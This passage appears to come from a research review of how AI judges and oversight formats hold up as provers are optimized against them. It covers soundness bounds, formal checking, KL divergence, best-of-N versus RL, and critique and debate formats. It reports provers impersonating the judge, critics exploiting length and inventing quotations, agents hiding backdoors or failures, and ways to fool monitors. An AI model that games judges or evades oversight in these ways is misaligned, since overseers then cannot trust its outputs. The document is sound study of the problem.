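gap = (1 − *a*) × FPR − *a* × (1 − TPR) ≤ 1 − *a*

| Setting | Accuracy before training | Ceiling on the gap | Gap after training |
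|---|---|---|---|
| 4B model, restricted reasoning | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points |
| 8B model, restricted reasoning | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points |
| 4B model, full reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points |
| 4B model, factual questions | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points |

The bound holds for every prover, but only because a pass rate can't exceed 100%. A judge that accepts every answer meets the bound exactly and has a catch rate of zero. The bound therefore limits how inflated a reported score can be, but it doesn't ensure that the judge catches any wrong answers. Calculating the bound from the prover's accuracy before training also assumes that training doesn't change that accuracy. This was roughly true here, but a prover rewarded for being wrong could push its accuracy towards zero and raise the bound towards 100 points.

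Zhou's *risk score* multiplies the starting false-positive rate by the share of wrong answers. It correctly predicted low risk for a Llama model whose judge accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers at the start. It did worse on four sizes of Qwen3, where the 8B model had the lowest score, about 0.30, but the second-largest gap. The 8B model's judge accepted only 44% of wrong answers before training but 93% afterwards.

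### A judge that answers first

The second bound is more useful. Suppose the judge writes its own answer without being influenced by the prover's, then accepts only if the two match exactly. To accept a wrong answer, the judge must have made the same mistake itself. If *s* is the judge's accuracy on the problems where the prover's answer is wrong, then

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − *s*

This is a soundness bound because a prover that can't influence the judge's answer gains nothing from persuasive writing. Zhou's 4B judge solved 93% of the problems, so the bound is 7%.

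| What the judge did | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Saw the answer, with instructions to solve the problem itself before scoring | 71.9% |
| Saw the answer, but had to write down its own before comparing | 1.2% |
| Solved the problem without seeing the prover's answer | 1.0% |

The first figure is ten times the ceiling, so the judge can't have been working independently, whatever its instructions were. Requiring a written answer first almost eliminated the problem. When Zhou used the third method as the training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs.

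The bound assumes, among other things, that the judge's answer is independent of the prover's. Hiding the prover's answer from the judge guarantees this, but having the judge write its own answer first does not, because the judge can still see the prover's text. A false-positive rate below the ceiling is consistent with independence but doesn't prove it. Zhou measured the 1.2% rate on answers that the prover had optimized against a different judging method, and didn't train a prover against this one. A prover trained against this method might learn to write text that changes the judge's own answer.

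The judge's accuracy also has to be measured on the problems that the prover gets wrong. A judge that solves 93% of all problems might solve only half of those, and the ceiling would then be 50%. This mattered less in Zhou's experiment because the prover, with its reasoning restricted, failed on many easy problems.

The catch-rate curve also depends on whether the judge solves each problem once or again for every attempt. If the judge solves it once and keeps that answer, the prover can succeed only where that answer is wrong, so the curve can't fall below *s* however many wrong answers the prover tries. If the judge solves the problem again for each attempt, it has a new chance each time to make a mistake that matches the prover's answer, and the curve can keep falling.

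The method works only if two answers can be compared exactly, which is easy for numbers and usually impossible for essays. Above all, it needs a judge that can solve the problem. In Zhou's best-of-16 test on programming problems, making a 1.7B judge commit to its own solution first widened the gap between approval and correctness from 58.8 to 63.7 points, because most of its solutions were wrong. For an 8B judge, the gap shrank from 37.8 to 22.7 points.

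A judge that solves 10% of the problems has a ceiling of 90%, which gives almost no protection. Under exact matching, it would also reject most correct answers, because it accepts only answers it has already found. That defeats the purpose of asking a more capable prover. The bound is tightest when the judge can solve most problems without the prover, which is when a bound is least needed. In the mathematics experiment, the judge solved 93% of problems and the prover about 20%, so a developer could have discarded the prover and used the judge's answers.

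### A partly formal check

Proof checkers avoid this difficulty because they can verify proofs they could never have found. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) gives a formal model in which the checker has zero probability of accepting a proof of a false statement. The remaining risk is that the formal statement doesn't mean what the user intended.

In *FormalJudge*, Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (a different Zhou, 2026) try to bring some of this certainty to judging AI agents, which carry out tasks using software tools. A language model breaks the user's request into rules and lists the facts needed to test them. Ordinary code reads some facts from the agent's log, and a language model extracts the rest. A model also writes the rules in Dafny, a language for formal verification, and the automatic solver Z3 proves whether the facts satisfy them.

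In one example, a user wants a trip for at most $800, with a hotel stay that starts on the day the flight arrives. The agent books a $450 flight arriving on 16 March and a $300 hotel from 15 March. The solver proves that the $750 total is within the budget but the dates break the rule. A judge reading the whole log might easily miss the one-day error.

The proof shows only that the verdict follows from the extracted facts and the written rules. One rule labels an agent deceptive if a tool failed, the agent gave a substantial answer anyway, and it didn't disclose the problem. A language model decides whether each of these happened. If it gets each one right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all three right only about 86% of the time. When it misses the tool failure, the solver still produces a valid proof that the rule doesn't apply.

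Zhou and colleagues' claim that the system is immune to persuasive manipulation is too strong, because the model has to read the agent's own final message to decide whether the agent disclosed a problem. They do acknowledge that most remaining errors come from the language models that write the rules and extract the facts.

As agents grew from 7 to 72 billion parameters, FormalJudge's accuracy at detecting deception stayed between 91% and 96%, while that of ordinary model judges fell from 78–85% to 62–71%. But testing larger agents doesn't show how FormalJudge would do against an agent trained against it. The test also suited FormalJudge, because the test's definition of deception was nearly the same as the rule about failed tools. On two other benchmarks, where AI models supplied the reference verdicts, FormalJudge agreed with them 64–84% of the time.

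In a separate test, GPT-4.1 inserted 348 violations into an agent's actions at four levels of sophistication. The levels differed in the kind of trick, not the effort behind it, and some of the simpler tricks were harder to catch. GPT-4.1 didn't train against FormalJudge, so the test doesn't show how the catch rate changes with optimization pressure.

The setup closest to optimization gave agents the formal rules and their own violations, then had them try again. Claude Opus 4.5's safety score rose from 70.7% to 99.8% in three rounds. These agents were trying to comply, but a dishonest agent could use the same feedback to learn which fact to fake.

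### The reply from those who measure

People who favour measurement object that bounds are often loose, and that none exist for most open-ended work. Zhang and colleagues exclude creative work, personal preferences and contested judgments because these have no agreed truth to check against. They also exclude claims about how a program behaves on every possible input.

Guan and colleagues note that efficient checking is provably impossible for arbitrary computations that query an outside source, such as human judgment. They obtain a guarantee for *robust* computations, whose result stays the same when a small share ε of the judgments change. To defend a wrong result, the prover must misreport more than that share. A judge who samples *k* of the reported judgments will miss every false one with probability at most (1 − ε)<sup>*k*</sup>. When ε is 5%, 59 samples bring this probability below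 5%.

In an experiment with images of handwritten digits, the method's judge needed a median of only about 76 queries to check computations that made up to 67 million. But the judge must be able to return the prover to a saved state, so that the prover can't adapt its later replies to earlier questions, and the guarantee fails if the prover has outside memory. The argument must also be robust, and many aren't, because one false step can change the conclusion.

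Guan and colleagues' guarantee also assumes that the consulted judgments are correct. This would be doubtful when deciding how relevant an experiment is to whether an AI system is scheming, an example from *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). Breaking a research question into parts may still leave several such judgments, on which experts disagree.

Even where a bound exists, someone has to supply its inputs. Zhang and colleagues' execution bound must hold however the prover presents its evidence, even when the prover is trying to make a check harder, and they point out that an average success rate doesn't establish this. No one can derive the number mathematically for a human judge, so in practice someone would have to estimate it by letting people try to confuse judges, which is the kind of testing the bound was supposed to replace.

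*Trust but Verify* (2026) accepts this limit for language-model judges. A judge near the edge of its ability may reject sound arguments or miss flawed ones, so the paper does not claim formal soundness and instead measures whether the judge's verdicts separate reliable answers from unreliable ones.

A limited claim of this kind can still help a developer choose between two judges. If one judge resists several different attacks for longer, that is a good reason to prefer it. Kirchner and colleagues interpret their own results this way, as evidence that an attacker would need more computing power. The strict view is right that such a claim doesn't cover a new kind of attack, and no statistical extrapolation from the old ones can extend it to one.

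The two approaches can also work on different parts of the same judge. In FormalJudge, the solver's logic needs no catch-rate curve, but the model that extracts the facts does. Researchers could train an agent to make that model misread a tool failure or a disclosure, and plot how often the agent succeeds as training continues.

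## Do samples, training steps and red-team hours measure the same pressure?

Researchers have used different units for the horizontal axis of a catch-rate curve. Khan and colleagues counted samples, Kirchner and colleagues counted RL steps, and Ziegler and colleagues counted minutes of human work. If these units measured the same thing, a developer could test a judge with best-of-N sampling, which takes little compute, and predict what a training run would do.

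Some researchers think best-of-N can stand in for moderate amounts of RL training. Both start from the same prover and favour the answers the judge scores highly. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Gould and colleagues that used best-of-N as a proxy for training debaters. Others object that training can apply far more pressure and can find strategies that the starting prover would almost never produce by chance.

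A simplified example shows how training could get further than random sampling. Suppose a wrong answer fools the judge only if the prover makes the right choice in three places: its opening, its false step and its final check. Each choice has ten equally likely options, one of which works, so a random answer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding. But if the judge's confidence rises with each right choice, a prover that learns from the scores can settle one choice at a time, which takes at most 30 tries. If the judge gives only a verdict on the whole answer, training has no such advantage, because the prover can't learn which choices are right until an answer happens to succeed.

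Training can even miss something that sampling would find. Lyu and colleagues ran an unseeded prover against a judge they had deliberately built with a loophole. The prover wrote the patterns they were tracking only 5 times in 76,800 answers and never learned to exploit them. At that rate, a best-of-N search would need about 15,000 samples to find one and could submit it immediately.

### KL divergence as a common axis

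The usual candidate for a common unit is the *KL divergence*, which measures how far optimization has moved the prover's distribution of answers. If the starting prover gives answer *y* with probability π₀(*y*) and the optimized one gives it with probability π(*y*), then

KL = average of ln(π(*y*) / π₀(*y*)), over answers drawn from the optimized prover

The KL is measured in nats. It is 0 if optimization changes nothing, and 1 if every answer the prover still gives becomes *e* (about 2.7) times as likely as before.

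With RL, researchers can estimate the KL from the two models' probabilities for a sample of answers. Best-of-N doesn't change the model, but it does change which answers come out, so it has a KL too, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. The standard formula is

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

To derive it, we rank all possible answers by the judge's score and assume no ties. For the starting prover, an answer's percentile *u* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Taking the best of N multiplies the probability of an answer at percentile *u* by N*u*<sup>N−1</sup>. The logarithm of that factor is ln N + (N − 1) ln *u*. Over the selected answers, ln *u* averages −1/N, so the logarithm averages ln N − (N − 1)/N.

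The formula gives about 1.8 nats for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. Each additional nat requires about 2.7 times as many samples, so best-of-N soon becomes impractical. Reaching 13.5 nats, where one of Wang's RL runs had its onset, would take about two million samples per question.

### Why the formula is only an upper bound

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which researchers had treated as exact for years, is only an upper bound. In their simplest example, the prover has two equally likely answers, one of which scores higher. However large N is, best-of-N can at most double the probability of the better answer, so the KL never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the value given by the formula grows without limit.

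The formula is nearly exact when the prover is unlikely to write the same answer twice. If no answer has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2N(N − 1)δ. For long worked solutions, δ might be one in a billion, which limits the error at N = 1,000 to 0.002 nats. Bare answers such as "$80" repeat often, so the same N can produce much less KL with them than with worked solutions. For bare answers, Beirami and colleagues propose an estimate based on how likely the chosen answer was under the starting prover.

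A yes-or-no judge causes a similar problem, because all the answers it accepts are tied. Consider again a prover that is always wrong and a judge that accepts a share *f* of its answers. If *p* is the chance that the judge accepts something within N tries, the KL is

*p* ln(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*))

| Tries (N) | Catch rate, *f* = 1% | Standard formula | Actual KL |
|---|---|---|---|
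| 16 | 85% | 1.8 nats | 0.3 nats |
| 100 | 37% | 3.6 nats | 2.3 nats |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 5.9 nats | 4.6 nats |
| 1,000,000 | Practically 0 | 12.8 nats | 4.6 nats |

The actual KL stops at ln(1/*f*), because the prover can't do better than submit only answers that the judge accepts.

The expression above is also the minimum KL that any method needs to raise the judge's false-positive rate from *f* to *p*. Best-of-N needs only this minimum here, because it makes accepted answers more common without changing their relative frequencies. RL also changes many other things. If training makes the prover open every answer with a phrase that it previously used once in 1,000 answers, that alone adds 6.9 nats. The formula gives the same KL for best-of-2,700, even if the phrase never changes a verdict.

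Some changes in Wang's provers added to the KL without giving them any new way to mislead. Against a Llama judge, the provers started to introduce the final answer differently. In two pairs that Wang checked at step 50, the provers' sampled answers had become 13 and 23 percentage points more accurate, mostly because the provers gave their single most likely answer more consistently. The accuracy of that most likely answer had barely changed.

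At the 13.5-nat onset in Wang's RL run, the judge accepted about 45% of wrong answers, up from 22%. In principle, a change of that size needs only about 0.14 nats, and best-of-3 sampling could produce it if tries were independent. The run is therefore equivalent to two million samples when measured by KL, but to only three when measured by its effect on the judge.

### What Gao and colleagues found

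The classic evidence on KL comes from a study of reward models, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which examined how real quality changes as a prover optimizes an imperfect score. Human labels were too expensive, so a *gold* reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced the human labelers. The study trained smaller *proxy* reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's preferences between pairs of answers. It then optimized a prover against a proxy, by best-of-N or by RL, and tracked the gold model's score.

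The gold score rose at first and later fell. Writing *d* for the square root of the KL, they found that two different formulas fitted the gain *R* in the gold score:

best-of-N: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

RL: *R* = *d*(α − β ln *d*)

Here α describes the early gain, and β describes how quickly overoptimization erodes it. The researchers fitted both separately for each method, and larger proxies had a smaller β. They chose the best-of-N form using data up to N = 1,000, then checked it in a new experiment with N up to 60,000, or about 10 nats.

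The formulas differ most clearly after the peak. The gain falls back to zero at four times the peak's KL for best-of-N, and at about 7.4 times for RL. RL also needed more KL to reach its peak. The KL grew roughly with the logarithm of N in best-of-N and with the square of the number of steps in RL, so doubling the length of an RL run would roughly quadruple its KL.

Gao and colleagues concluded that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimization between methods, though it worked well within one method. Provers with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL, and penalizing KL during RL had much the same effect as stopping early.

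The proxy's score was a better common axis. At the same proxy score, best-of-N and RL had fairly similar gold scores, although RL did worse at first and eventually reached a higher peak. But if a study plots a judge's catch rate for wrong answers against the score that same judge gives them, the two axes mostly measure the same thing. It makes more sense to measure the catch rate with a held-out judge. A researcher could stop both methods at the same average score from the training judge, then compare how many wrong answers the held-out judge catches.

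Both formulas describe the gold score, not catch rates. The gold score averages over good and bad answers, and it rises early on because the answers really improve. Wang's runs showed hardly any such improvement.

### Later work on the formulas

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the RL formula to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. When GPT-4's verdicts replaced the gold score, the formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL.

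The main recent revision adds the amount of training data as a variable. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) analyse a simplified model in which the gold scores of answers are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. They prove that no method can gain more than σ√(2K) from K nats of KL, which explains why the gain in the older experiments at first rose with the square root of KL. They also prove that if the proxy learned from M comparisons, the gain can grow only with about √(ln M), however much KL the prover uses. Optimizing beyond roughly ln M nats therefore brings no further benefit and may do harm.

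Their experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, up to 300,000 comparisons and best-of-N with N up to 8,192. The best gold score each proxy could reach followed √(ln M) closely. The evidence for the square root is weaker, because plain ln M often fitted almost as well. In one setting, ln M explained 99.0% of the variation, against 99.2% for √(ln M).

Aouad and colleagues got similar results when they replaced best-of-N with *tilting*, an idealized form of RL that makes each answer more likely in proportion to the exponential of its score. Tilting only reweighted the same 8,192 answers that best-of-N chose from, so it could never produce an answer that sampling had missed. The similar results therefore don't show that best-of-N and RL are interchangeable. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with real training to future work.

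Theoretical comparisons have the same limitation. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) cites a proof that best-of-N becomes equivalent, in a limit, to the ideal solution of RL under a fixed KL constraint. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) derives the per-token distance between the two as answers grow long. These results are good reasons to use best-of-N as a model of a perfect optimizer, but real RL works through many small updates and, on the evidence from Gao and colleagues, uses KL much less efficiently than best-of-N.

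### Search against training in a word game

One experiment with deliberately flawed judges used the game Codenames to compare search and training directly. The prover sees six good words and four bad ones and gives a one-word clue. A fixed program guesses words in order of their similarity to the clue and stops when it guesses a bad one. The true score is the number of good words it guesses. The judge assesses the clue but underrates the danger from two of the bad words.

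The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with RL in three output formats. In the first, the judge saw only the clue. In the second, the prover also listed its targets, the words it expected the program to guess. In the third, a critic could name a bad word that would come before one of the targets. None of the formats corrected this flaw.

They also added an *adversarial incentive*, an extra reward for any gap between the flawed judge's assessment and a flawless judge's. This tests whether a format looks safe only because the prover had no reason to exploit it.

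Finally, a best-of-8 search replaced the trained model. It drew eight random clues, worked out the best targets and critiques for each, and kept a clue with the highest reward. The table gives the true scores.

| Output format | Trained, no incentive | Trained, incentive of 0.75 | Best-of-8, no incentive | Best-of-8, incentive of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clue only | 2.69 | 1.46 | 2.24 | 1.16 |
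| Clue and targets | 2.76 | 2.38 | 2.20 | 1.13 |
| Clue, targets and critiques | 2.60 | 2.40 | 2.25 | 1.16 |

For the trained model, the incentive lowered the true score by 1.23 points with the clue alone, 0.38 with targets and 0.20 with critiques. With the clue alone, the judge's score fell only from 4.26 to 3.94. In a separate test where the judge ignored just one bad word, an incentive half as strong lowered the true score by about 0.65 and the judge's by about 0.05. In the format with targets, even a 0.3-point loss required a worse flaw in the judge and twice the incentive.

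The search lost about 1.1 points in every format. Testing only the trained model would therefore suggest that targets and critiques made the judge much more robust, while testing only the search would suggest they made no difference. So best-of-N isn't reliably the weaker attack. A likely reason is that the search tries each clue on the actual game, so it can exploit random quirks in the program's measure of similarity, whereas the trained model has to predict them. The researchers weren't sure of this explanation.

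The comparison is also rather loose. It uses N = 8 because the true scores at that setting were closest on average to the trained model's, so it matches the two by results rather than by effort. And the judges were short programs with known flaws, which may behave quite differently from a language model or a person.

### What each unit leaves out

The number of samples per question doesn't show how many questions the attacker has to answer, and best-of-N has to start again on each one. A training run the size of Lyu and colleagues' generates 76,800 answers, as many as best-of-100 on 768 questions. Spread over 10,000 questions, that many answers would allow fewer than eight tries each. As the number of questions grows, training therefore needs fewer answers relative to best-of-N, as long as the trick learned in training works on the other questions too.

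Some evidence suggests that tricks for fooling a judge carry over well to new problems. In an experiment on competition-style mathematics, Kenton and colleagues trained provers on only a fifth of their problems. The prover rewarded for correct answers improved quickly on those problems but did much worse on new ones. A prover rewarded for convincing a weaker judge had a smaller gap between old and new problems. They suggest that a judge's exploitable errors may be the same across all questions, whereas mathematical skills are more specific.

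The number of RL steps leaves out nearly everything about the training recipe. Lyu and colleagues used 256 answers per step, while Wang used 64 and a learning rate three times as high, so a hundred steps in one experiment has no fixed equivalent in the other. The reward also matters, because Wang's provers received the judge's confidence, which, unlike a bare verdict, can show that an answer is nearly good enough.

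The number of red-team hours needed to fool a judge depends on the attacker, their tools and the feedback they get. Feedback could matter even more than the highlighting tool did for Ziegler and colleagues' contractors. In the example with three choices, an attacker who sees the judge's confidence needs at most 30 tries, while one who sees only verdicts may need hundreds. If both work equally fast, the first could fool the judge in an hour, while the second could take more than a day.

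KL divergence doesn't help measure the pressure from human attackers, because there is no starting distribution of what a person would have written. A researcher could calculate how improbable a human-written answer is under the prover, but this would mostly measure the answer's length and wording, since any ordinary paragraph is extremely improbable word for word.

### Why a capability gap is a different axis

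A prover can also fool a judge because it is more capable, without trying any harder. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this with games between an overseer and a model trying to defeat it. They gave each model a separate Elo rating for each role. The overseer's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10<sup>(E<sub>H</sub> − E<sub>G</sub>)/400</sup>)

where E<sub>G</sub> is the overseer's rating and E<sub>H</sub> its opponent's. Equal ratings give the overseer a 50% chance, and a 400-point disadvantage gives it about 9%. They then plotted these ratings against each model's general ability, taken from its Chatbot Arena score.

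The slopes depended heavily on the game. In debates about common misconceptions, judges' ratings rose with general ability, while debaters' ratings stayed flat. When the task was to hide a backdoor in a program, the attackers' ratings rose steeply with general ability and the overseers' hardly rose.

These experiments varied which models played, but not how many answers a model could try or how long it trained against the overseer. Each pair of prover and judge has its own curve of catch rate against effort, so more effort moves a pair further along its curve, while a larger capability gap means a different curve. A weak prover with 1,000 tries may fool a judge more often than a strong prover with one.

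In some tasks, effort might compensate for ability. Engels and colleagues found that stronger models won more backdoor games because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely to deceive the overseer than those of weaker models. A weaker model could perhaps catch up by writing many backdoors and testing which ones worked. The amount of extra effort needed to offset a given gap in ability would be specific to that task, and someone would have to measure it.

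### Which conversions are defensible

| Conversion | When it is defensible |
|---|---|
| One value of N to another | With the same prover, judge, format and questions, using the counts for each question |
| N to KL | When answers rarely repeat and scores rarely tie; otherwise the formula gives only an upper limit |
| RL steps to KL | By measuring the KL of saved copies from that run |
| KL to catch rate | As a lower limit on the catch rate |
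| Best-of-N to RL | Roughly, at the same score from the training judge, when comparing a held-out judge's catch rates |
| Red-team hours to samples or steps | Not in general |

The fourth conversion is the only one that holds for every method. If a judge accepts 1% of the starting prover's wrong answers, any optimizer needs a KL divergence of at least 1.6 nats from the starting prover, measured on wrong answers only, to bring the judge's catch rate below 50%. This is seldom reassuring, because RL often moves the prover much further.

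Attacking one judge with both a red team and best-of-N gives a rate for converting hours into samples, but the rate might be completely different for the next judge. If the team needs two hours to fool the first judge and best-of-N needs 400 samples, an hour equals 200 samples for that judge. In the word game, the relative strength of search and training changed with the output format alone, and Kirchner and colleagues' judges sometimes became harder to fool with one kind of attack but not with another.

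When no conversion between units is available, plotting a separate curve for each method in its own unit is better than forcing them all onto one axis. The curves would be easier to compare if reports also gave the number of verdicts the attacker got from the judge, the number of questions the attack covered, and its cost in computing or wages. Reports should also describe the feedback the attacker received, since a verdict, a confidence score and a written explanation offer very different amounts of help. For RL, researchers can add the KL at each checkpoint, and for human red-teamers, their experience and tools. A developer who plans to train against the judge should give most weight to the RL curve, even if the best-of-N curve has many more points.

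## Does the best output format change as pressure grows?

A developer can usually change the output format more easily than the judge, since asking for a critique takes one prompt and a better judge may not exist. Most comparisons of formats use a single level of optimization pressure, often zero. Their rankings may not hold at other levels, because the accuracy curves for two formats can cross, as the curves for two judges did in an earlier example.

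Suppose that one judge works with two formats. Under format A, every wrong answer has a 1% chance of acceptance. Under format B, wrong answers to a tenth of the questions have a 50% chance, and wrong answers to the rest have none. Format B might require quotations from a source, where most wrong answers have nothing to quote but a few questions have a genuine passage that misleads. If tries are independent, the catch rates after N tries are

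format A: 0.99<sup>N</sup>

format B: 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5<sup>N</sup>

| Tries (N) | Catch rate, format A | Catch rate, format B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 95.0% |
| 5 | 95.1% | 90.3% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 90.0% |
| 11 | 89.5% | 90.0% |
| 20 | 81.8% | 90.0% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 90.0% |

With one answer per question, the judge accepts five times as many wrong answers under format B as under format A. From 11 tries on, it accepts more under format A, and by 100 tries it accepts 63% under format A and 10% under format B.

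### What to compare

The *start* of each curve is the catch rate before optimization, which is 99% for format A and 95% for format B. An ordinary benchmark measures only the start.

The *slope* is how much the catch rate falls with each extra unit of pressure, and it can change along the curve. A second try lowers the catch rate by about 1 percentage point under format A and 2.5 points under format B. An eleventh try lowers it by 0.9 points under format A and almost nothing under format B. An experimenter who stopped after two or three tries would therefore conclude that format B started out worse and was getting worse faster.

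The *floor* is the level below which the catch rate never falls. It is zero for format A and 90% for format B. Under format B, the judge would reject every wrong answer to 90% of the questions.

The *crossing point*, where the two curves meet, needs an uncertainty interval because small errors in the curves can move it a long way. If an experimenter tests 200 questions and finds 20 vulnerable ones, the true share of vulnerable questions could be from about 6% to 14%. The crossing could then be anywhere between about 6 and 15 tries, even if the 1% for format A is exact.

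A developer who knows how many tries to expect can choose the format with the higher catch rate at that number. Format A is better by about 5 points with 4 tries per question, and format B is better by about 5 points with 16. For a developer who doesn't know how many tries to expect, format B is probably the better choice, because it is never more than 6 points worse than format A and can be up to 90 points better.

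Earlier research on image classifiers found that their ranking can reverse as the attacks get stronger. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, compared several training methods on a standard set of small photographs. An attacker could change every pixel slightly, up to a limit. With a limit of 1/255 of the brightness range, a classifier trained on attacked images had an error rate of 38%, against 43% for one trained with a different robust method. With a limit of 4/255, the order reversed, and the error rates were 68% and 57% respectively. Of 22 recent papers on robustness that they checked, 12 gave results for only one limit. These limits measure the size of the change, not the effort behind it, but reporting judge accuracy at only one level of pressure can mislead in the same way.

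### Critiques and rebuttals during training

Kenton and colleagues (2026) compared output formats while training a prover by RL on competition-style mathematics problems. The prover was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights stayed fixed. On its own, the judge solved about two thirds of the problems. The prover began slightly below that level and soon passed it.

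The judge saw only a solution in the simplest format, a solution and a critique in the second, and a solution, a critique and the prover's rebuttal in the third. One model played both prover and critic, with different prompts. The judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The prover's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remainder. The researchers also trained a prover with a program that checked its answers against the known ones, to get an approximate ceiling.

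When the judge saw only solutions, the Matthews correlation coefficient between its verdicts and the truth fell steadily during training while the prover's reward kept rising. When the judge also saw a critique, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer. The prover's accuracy on held-out problems followed the same pattern.

| What supplied the reward | Prover's peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge, solution alone | 0.726 |
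| Judge, solution and critique | 0.747 |
| Program with the known answers | 0.773 |

The critique recovered about 45% of the gap between the solution-only format and the ceiling, a small gain of two percentage points. The difference after the peak probably matters more, since accuracy declined in the solution-only runs but held steady in the runs with a critique. A developer who lacks the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a format whose accuracy stays near its peak is much safer to train with.

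Without a critic, the prover learned to add commentary that impersonated the judge, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions did this. The judge's own written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the prover still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed, but it didn't impersonate the judge.

The comparison has a serious weakness, though, because each training step probably changed the prover's solutions much less in the runs with a critique than in the solution-only runs. The runs with a critique used a learning rate four times lower to keep training stable, and only half of each batch trained the solutions. The judge's correlation would then fall more slowly per step even if the critiques did nothing. The three solution-only runs differed only in their random seed, so they can't be used to test this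 explanation. Peak accuracy is better evidence because it doesn't depend on how quickly the prover reaches the peak, although a lower learning rate could affect the peak too.

### A weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The judge's correlation now clearly held up best with a critique and a rebuttal, next best with a critique alone, and worst with only the solution. The prover's accuracy followed the same order. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, adding the rebuttal had shown no advantage. The best format therefore depends on the judge as well as the pressure.

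The rebuttal helped even though the arguments were poor. Against the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the prover had misread the problem, and the prover's rebuttals used capital letters and accusations. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it saw the whole exchange.

Based on one comparison, the researchers suggest that how fast a judge deteriorates may matter more than its level of performance. The weakened judge with a rebuttal started at a lower correlation than the normal judge with a critique, but the two declined at similar rates, and the provers reached nearly the same accuracy. This makes sense for training, where a mediocre judge can still reward correct solutions more often than wrong ones, but less sense for someone who relies on the judge to accept or reject individual answers, because a judge with a steady catch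 rate of 50% still misses half of the wrong answers.

### Formats that did worse

Two plausible alternative output formats made things worse. In one, the prover had to write its solution as numbered steps of limited length. Short steps should be easier to check, but the prover's accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and then fell faster. Kenton and colleagues suspect that formatting took effort away from the mathematics.

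In the other, the judge saw two solutions and chose the better one. The researchers had hoped that a correct solution would expose the flaws in a wrong one beside it. But the prover learned to exploit this judge faster than one that saw a single solution, even after the researchers matched the number of judgments. The judge's choices gave the prover an efficient signal about the judge's preferences, many of which had nothing to do with correctness.

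Critiques worked only with a word limit. In preliminary runs without one, critiques grew longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long critiques. In their summary of the work, Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy then collapsed. The main runs capped critiques at 50, 100 or 150 words. The researchers think a critic will hack the judge by default unless something restrains it, but acknowledge that a short limit may also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error.

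"An answer with a critique" covers at least two formats, one that limits the critique's length and one that doesn't, and their curves of judge accuracy against optimization pressure are very different. Without a limit, the judge reads more information and might do better before the critic is trained, but it does much worse after the critic has learned to exploit length. A benchmark that tests prompted critics once would not reveal this.

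A format that looks promising in theory can also fail once training begins. Theorists designed prover–estimator debate to counter arguments that are persuasive but too hard to evaluate. Guan and Hou (2026) found in *When Debate Fails* that training led the models to exploit weaknesses in the estimator or to settle on exchanges that carried no information.

### Search over solutions, critiques and rebuttals

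Best-of-N lets a researcher apply pressure to each participant separately. Gould, Martin and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment used it in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), partly as a less expensive substitute for RL. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. After reading each exchange, a weaker judge, usually Qwen3.6-35B, gave the probability that the solution was correct.

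The selection works from the inside out. For each critique, the prover can choose the rebuttal that raises the judge's score most. For each solution, the critic can choose the critique that lowers the score most. The solution's value is its expected score after these choices, and the prover submits the solution with the highest value among *n*. An invented example without rebuttals shows how this can change the result:

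| Judge's score | Correct solution | Wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| No critique | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| After critique 1 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| After critique 2 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Average over critiques | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| After the strongest critique | 0.65 | 0.15 |

The prover submits the wrong solution when there is no critique, because the judge prefers it. It submits the correct one when the critic writes either an average critique or the strongest one. Optimizing the critic widens the gap between the two solutions' scores but doesn't change which solution scores higher.

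The real results differed among three kinds of task:

| Task | Solution alone, as *n* rises from 1 to 20 | Adding a critique | Adding a rebuttal as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Judge's score rises, accuracy falls | Removes the fall in accuracy | Raises accuracy further |
| Grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | Accuracy rises about 20 points | Raises accuracy | Raises accuracy further |
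| Formal proofs (miniF2F in Lean) | Selection overfits to the judge | Reduces the overfitting | Lowers accuracy |

With one solution per question (*n* = 1), all three formats give the same accuracy, because the prover submits a random solution whatever the judge thinks. Their accuracy can differ only when the prover selects from several solutions. On the programming problems, the solution-only format is clearly the worst at *n* = 20, but a test at *n* = 1 would not show this.

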